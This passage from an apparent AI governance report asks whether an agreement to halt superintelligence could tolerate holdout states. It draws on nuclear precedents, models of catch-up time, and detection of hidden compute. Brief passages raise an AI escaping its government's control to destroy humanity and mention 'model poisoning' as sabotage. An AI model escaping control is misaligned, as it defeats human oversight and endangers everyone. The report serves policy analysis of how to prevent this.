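Ordinary electronics do get past the controls. Investigators who took apart Iranian drones used in Ukraine found many Western-made chips inside. Those were mostly cheap parts with many uses, and a drone needs only a few dozen, so they are weak evidence that Iran could collect 1,000 expensive AI processors. The more worrying route for North Korea runs through China, where smuggled AI chips are already on sale. Much of North Korea's banned trade has crossed its border with China.

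Both countries have also had some access to AI without owning the chips. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts used by hackers linked to the two governments. Export controls on hardware do not stop someone from using a model over the internet under a false name. Companies can close an account once they recognise the user, but they cannot cut off access to a model running on the user's own machines.

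### Are data centres easier to bomb than Fordow?

Governments that failed to keep chips from an outsider might consider destroying them. The 2026 war produced the first solid evidence of what this involves. On 1 March, Iran sent Shahed 136 drones against two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, had confirmed that both were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had meant to hit the Bahrain site, but Just Security considered the intended target unclear.

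In September AWS said it could not restore several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Fire, power cuts and water from the firefighting had added to the damage from the explosions.

These data centres were much more vulnerable than Fordow's deep halls, which required 13.6-tonne bombs. A Shahed is a cheap, slow drone with a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms. According to experts cited by the trade publication Bisnow, most data centres were never designed to withstand such attacks.

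That may change. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But a buried data centre would still need surface connections for its large power supply and for removing heat. A large one would probably need more openings than Fordow, where the Americans aimed at two ventilation shafts, so it would be harder to protect at the same depth.

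But destroying a data center achieves less than destroying a nuclear plant. AWS said that most customers in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying surviving data. A government with a copy of its model in another city would lose its chips and some months of work, but keep the model. Iran's most dangerous material also apparently survived the strikes there, but uranium can't be copied and stored in several places as a model can.

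The attacker also has to know what a data centre is doing. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the data centres it hit. Inspectors had left no doubt about what Fordow was used for. The attacks in the Gulf also interrupted banking, payments and delivery services across the region, Fortune reported, whereas Fordow had no ordinary customers. A government that attacked a commercial data centre to stop one training run would also disrupt services for everyone else using it.

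## Whether an AI agreement could tolerate a holdout

India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and have never joined the NPT, but the treaty has survived for more than fifty years. If a few states refused to join an agreement to limit AI, its members would have to decide whether they could tolerate that too.

### The nuclear states that stayed outside

Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, according to Robichaud's history in Asterisk, and has never confirmed it. Two years later, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the treaty as long as Israel neither tested a weapon nor announced that it had one.

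India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998. The Security Council condemned the tests, and the United States imposed sanctions on both countries. It lifted most of the sanctions in 2001, when it wanted both countries' help after the attacks of 11 September.

India did best of the three, because it kept its nuclear weapons and still got the trade that the treaty offers to countries that give them up. The Nuclear Suppliers Group normally bars nuclear sales to a country that does not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites, but it made an exception for India in 2008. In return, India opened its civilian reactors to IAEA inspectors, though it kept its military plants closed to them.

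These exceptions did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. Robichaud recalls a secret 1963 study in which the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, expected eight more countries to be able to get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only four of them ever got it, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

Deterrence made the holdouts easier to tolerate, because each had a government that others could threaten with retaliation. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025, but both times stopped well short of nuclear war.

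The damage a nuclear holdout can do also depends on how many weapons it has. Analysts credit Israel with about 90 warheads and India and Pakistan with fewer than 200 each, while the United States and Russia have thousands. Another small arsenal makes the world more dangerous, but it does not by itself defeat the treaty's purpose. (The harm is not strictly proportional. Some climate scientists think that smoke from a war between India and Pakistan could cause famine far beyond South Asia.)

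Tolerating holdouts still did harm. A. Q. Khan's network grew out of Pakistan's weapons programme and sold centrifuge technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. North Korea and Iran, the treaty's two hardest recent cases, therefore both got help from a country outside it.

### No tolerance for a single superintelligence

If a holdout built superintelligence, other countries might not be able to rely on either deterrence or limited damage. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Threatening a government with retaliation would not restrain an AI system that had escaped the government's control. A single uncontrolled superintelligence could also be enough to kill everyone, whereas a country with one nuclear bomb can destroy only one city.

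Scher and colleagues add that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be far higher than the risks governments accept elsewhere. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The argument against tolerating a holdout depends more on how suddenly AI becomes powerful than on whether a superintelligence escapes control. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival who kept control of a very powerful AI would also threaten other states' survival. But if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, and a holdout's progress would look more like part of an ordinary arms race.

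Even people who hold this view would tolerate some kinds of refusal. A country without a large cluster of AI chips would threaten nobody by declining to sign. Scher and colleagues also accept some risk for political reasons. They estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke out might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models, which leaves much less time to stop a violator.

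### Tolerance while the holdout is far behind

Members could also tolerate a holdout as long as they had time to respond to it. Barnett thinks a few non-complying states might be manageable through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, unless those states held too many untracked chips.

A holdout's lag behind the leaders understates how much time they have. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. In the simplest version of the model,

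catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If copying contributes four times as much as research, *u* is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A follower six months behind then needs a year to catch up. A holdout with hardly any researchers would need much longer, because it would have to make most of the remaining progress itself.

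But the time to respond shrinks during a pause, even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, while the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but the mechanism is plausible. The time shrinks because the follower keeps getting more chips, so a holdout that could not buy any would not gain this way. Tolerating a holdout is therefore much safer when members also control chip exports.

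### Would informed governments race at all?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that members would hardly need to force anyone. They start from the usual case for racing, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a state that raced would risk being attacked by its rivals and losing control of an extremely powerful system. Even if it won, the few people in charge of that system might be able to overthrow their own government. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody raced.

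They call the situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. If two states both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state would race only out of fear that the other was racing. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. Even inspections that are far from perfect could provide that much confidence.

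Gan assumes the opposite, that a government would expect to gain by racing alone. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, so monitoring has to deter each country from cheating. Both sets of numbers are illustrations and aren't based on evidence about what governments believe.

The nuclear record offers some support for Katzke and Futerman, because most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. But Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get the bomb. The behaviour of AI companies is harder to interpret. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, yet Anthropic keeps building more powerful models. Perhaps understanding the danger is not enough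 to make a company stop, or perhaps each company races only because the others do, as a trust dilemma would predict.

The argument is weakest for holdouts. It depends on governments being well informed and caring most about survival, which may be true of most of an agreement's members. But the governments that stayed out would tend to be those that doubted the danger or expected to gain by ignoring it.

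### The great powers as the weak point

The countries that create an agreement may threaten it more than small outsiders do. The Iran deal collapsed after the United States left it, and a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Both countries had helped create the arrangements they damaged. A note in the treaty from If Anyone Builds It cites another example, a 1987 agreement with no end date in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned most of their intermediate-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the limits.

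A great-power holdout would also leave the others much less time to respond. In Gan's model, a rival that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring such a rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal that depends on the great powers in this way. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart five years later. The group gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in this scenario, and thinks those odds make it not worth trying. A reader replied on the group's blog that China could gain even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would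 have slowed the United States. This is a fair objection to any pause that sets back the leader more than the follower, though China would also slow its own declared projects.

Small holdouts could still do harm, but an AI agreement could probably survive the loss of almost any state other than the United States or China. It would end if it lost either of those two.

### A test for tolerance

A simple test, which is this report's own, puts these arguments on a common scale. Members can tolerate a refusal if

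time to detect a project + time to stop it < time the project needs

All three times are counted from the start of the project. The time to stop it includes making the political decision as well as acting on it. The time the project needs runs until it is too late to stop, which may be well before the project is finished.

Gan gives a similar condition, that detecting a secret advance and then responding to it must take less time than the follower needs to catch up. But in Gan's model the leader responds by restarting its own development, which does not stop the other project.

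Other governments did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, although they knew immediately that it was ending the freeze on its plutonium plants. North Korea announced the decision on 12 December 2002 and tested a bomb almost 46 months later. By its own account, it had finished reprocessing its stored fuel rods by the middle of 2003. American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. A strike on Yongbyon after the reprocessing would probably have missed the plutonium, so other governments had about six months to use force and somewhat longer to negotiate. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the nuclear test.

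For a data centre, the table adds three months for training a model to Finke's construction times, which are about four months at record speed and 12 months for a gigawatt site. It uses an assumed detection time of six months, roughly the time between the start of work on North Korea's new enrichment building and the IAEA's first public remarks about it.

| Project | Time to detect | Time the project needs | Time left to stop it |
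|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium, from December 2002 | None | About 6 months until the plutonium could be hidden | About 6 months |
| Gigawatt data centre | 6 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Data centre built at record speed | 6 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s | Unknown | About 1 month to exceed the draft treaty's limit | Probably none |

Nine months would be enough time for a determined government to respond, but not for the procedures used against Iran. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to refer the case to the Security Council. The Board's earlier finding, in September 2005, led to UN sanctions only in December 2006. A month would be enough only if members had agreed on their response beforehand. The hidden cluster is the least dangerous of the AI projects, even though it looks worst, because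 the draft sets its limit so low.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about ten megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site a tenth that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. In the one test the paper relies on, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed every one below.

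That result assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, according to the paper, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The paper also leaves open what should happen after detection, the stage at which the response to North Korea failed.

Inspectors could search more thoroughly inside a member state. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a covert project in the United States that splits its chips among 130 small sites. About 235,000 American sites could each hide a group of 16 chips. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 130.

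The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Inspectors would choose suspicious sites, so these inspections could achieve more than 20 random visits, but the shortfall is still very large. A state that never joined, or has left, would not have to admit any inspectors.

### A holdout with nuclear weapons

A holdout is hardest to tolerate when it already has nuclear weapons, because members might detect its AI project early and still be unwilling to attack it. Barnett recognises that leaders might not commit to using force, but expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would also be worried enough to enforce the agreement.

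The 1994 crisis gives some reason for doubt. American officials were worried about North Korea's reactor but held back from a strike, partly out of concern for South Korea. North Korea had at most one or two bombs then and has dozens now.

Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state facing a rival's superintelligence project might risk a limited attack using cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the rival would not respond with full force. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air bases, and a month later Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Neither led to nuclear retaliation. But in both cases the countries were already fighting, and the targets were not projects on which a government might have staked its future.

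Members would probably try to sabotage a holdout's AI development before bombing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists cyberattacks and "model poisoning", which means corrupting a rival's model. Sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but it may also be less effective. American cyberattacks did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

If members cannot stop a project once it has begun, they have to prevent it from starting. For North Korea, that means keeping large numbers of AI chips out of the country. The same approach might work against Russia, which makes no advanced AI chips. It would require China's full cooperation in both cases, and it would not work if China were the holdout.

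The members' last option would be to resume their own AI development to stay ahead. Gan finds that a threat to do this is believable if the influence a government expects to recover is worth more than the added cost and danger of a race. In the main example, the influence is worth 1.2 and the cost and danger come to 0.8, so the government restarts.

The result changes when racing is more dangerous. In a version where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting while its rival advances. Its threat to abandon the pause becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. A holdout therefore has less to fear from such threats when the case for an agreement is stronger.

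### Several holdouts at once

Barnett also warns that AI development may spread to more countries, and that fewer of them may align with the United States or China. A deal between the United States and China would then bring in fewer of the others.

Each additional holdout would make an agreement to halt superintelligence more likely to fail. Suppose each holdout independently has a 5 per cent chance of completing a forbidden project before anyone stops it. With ten holdouts, the agreement would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing. An agreement that could survive one exception might still fail if that exception led other countries to seek their own. The exemption for India shows how attractive exceptions can be when the country concerned is a large market and a useful partner.

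### How much depends on the agreement's aim

An agreement to halt superintelligence could tolerate a state that refused to sign, but not one that was building a capable project. Monitoring that would deter most cheating would not reliably stop a government that cheated anyway. At the start of the pause in Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that tried it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

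Gan's formula implies that cutting this to 5 per cent would take about eight times as much monitoring, several times more than either country in the example would pay for. Deterrence is therefore too weak for an agreement with this aim, which needs a stronger defence such as keeping chips away from possible violators.

An agreement to slow the leaders could tolerate a holdout more easily. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 27 per cent if both pause for a year, and to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses, so a holdout six months behind barely reduces the benefit of a one-year pause. If both countries paused for two years, the risk would fall to 7 per cent, but the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months.

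These figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent, hardly lower than the risk from racing. Whether the leaders can tolerate a holdout while they slow down therefore depends partly on what they could do about the holdout after they finished.

An agreement to limit misuse, for example by terrorists or criminals, would be closest to the NPT, because one more country with a dangerous model would add to the harm without defeating the agreement's purpose. If the holdout's models were a year behind, defenders would also have a year to fix software or prepare for a new kind of attack. The exception would be a holdout that let anyone download its models, since terrorists and criminals everywhere could then use them.

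Barnett argues that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, at least if they want to be confident that others are complying. The main advantage of only slowing or steering development would be that members could miss a violation and still keep most of the agreement's benefits.
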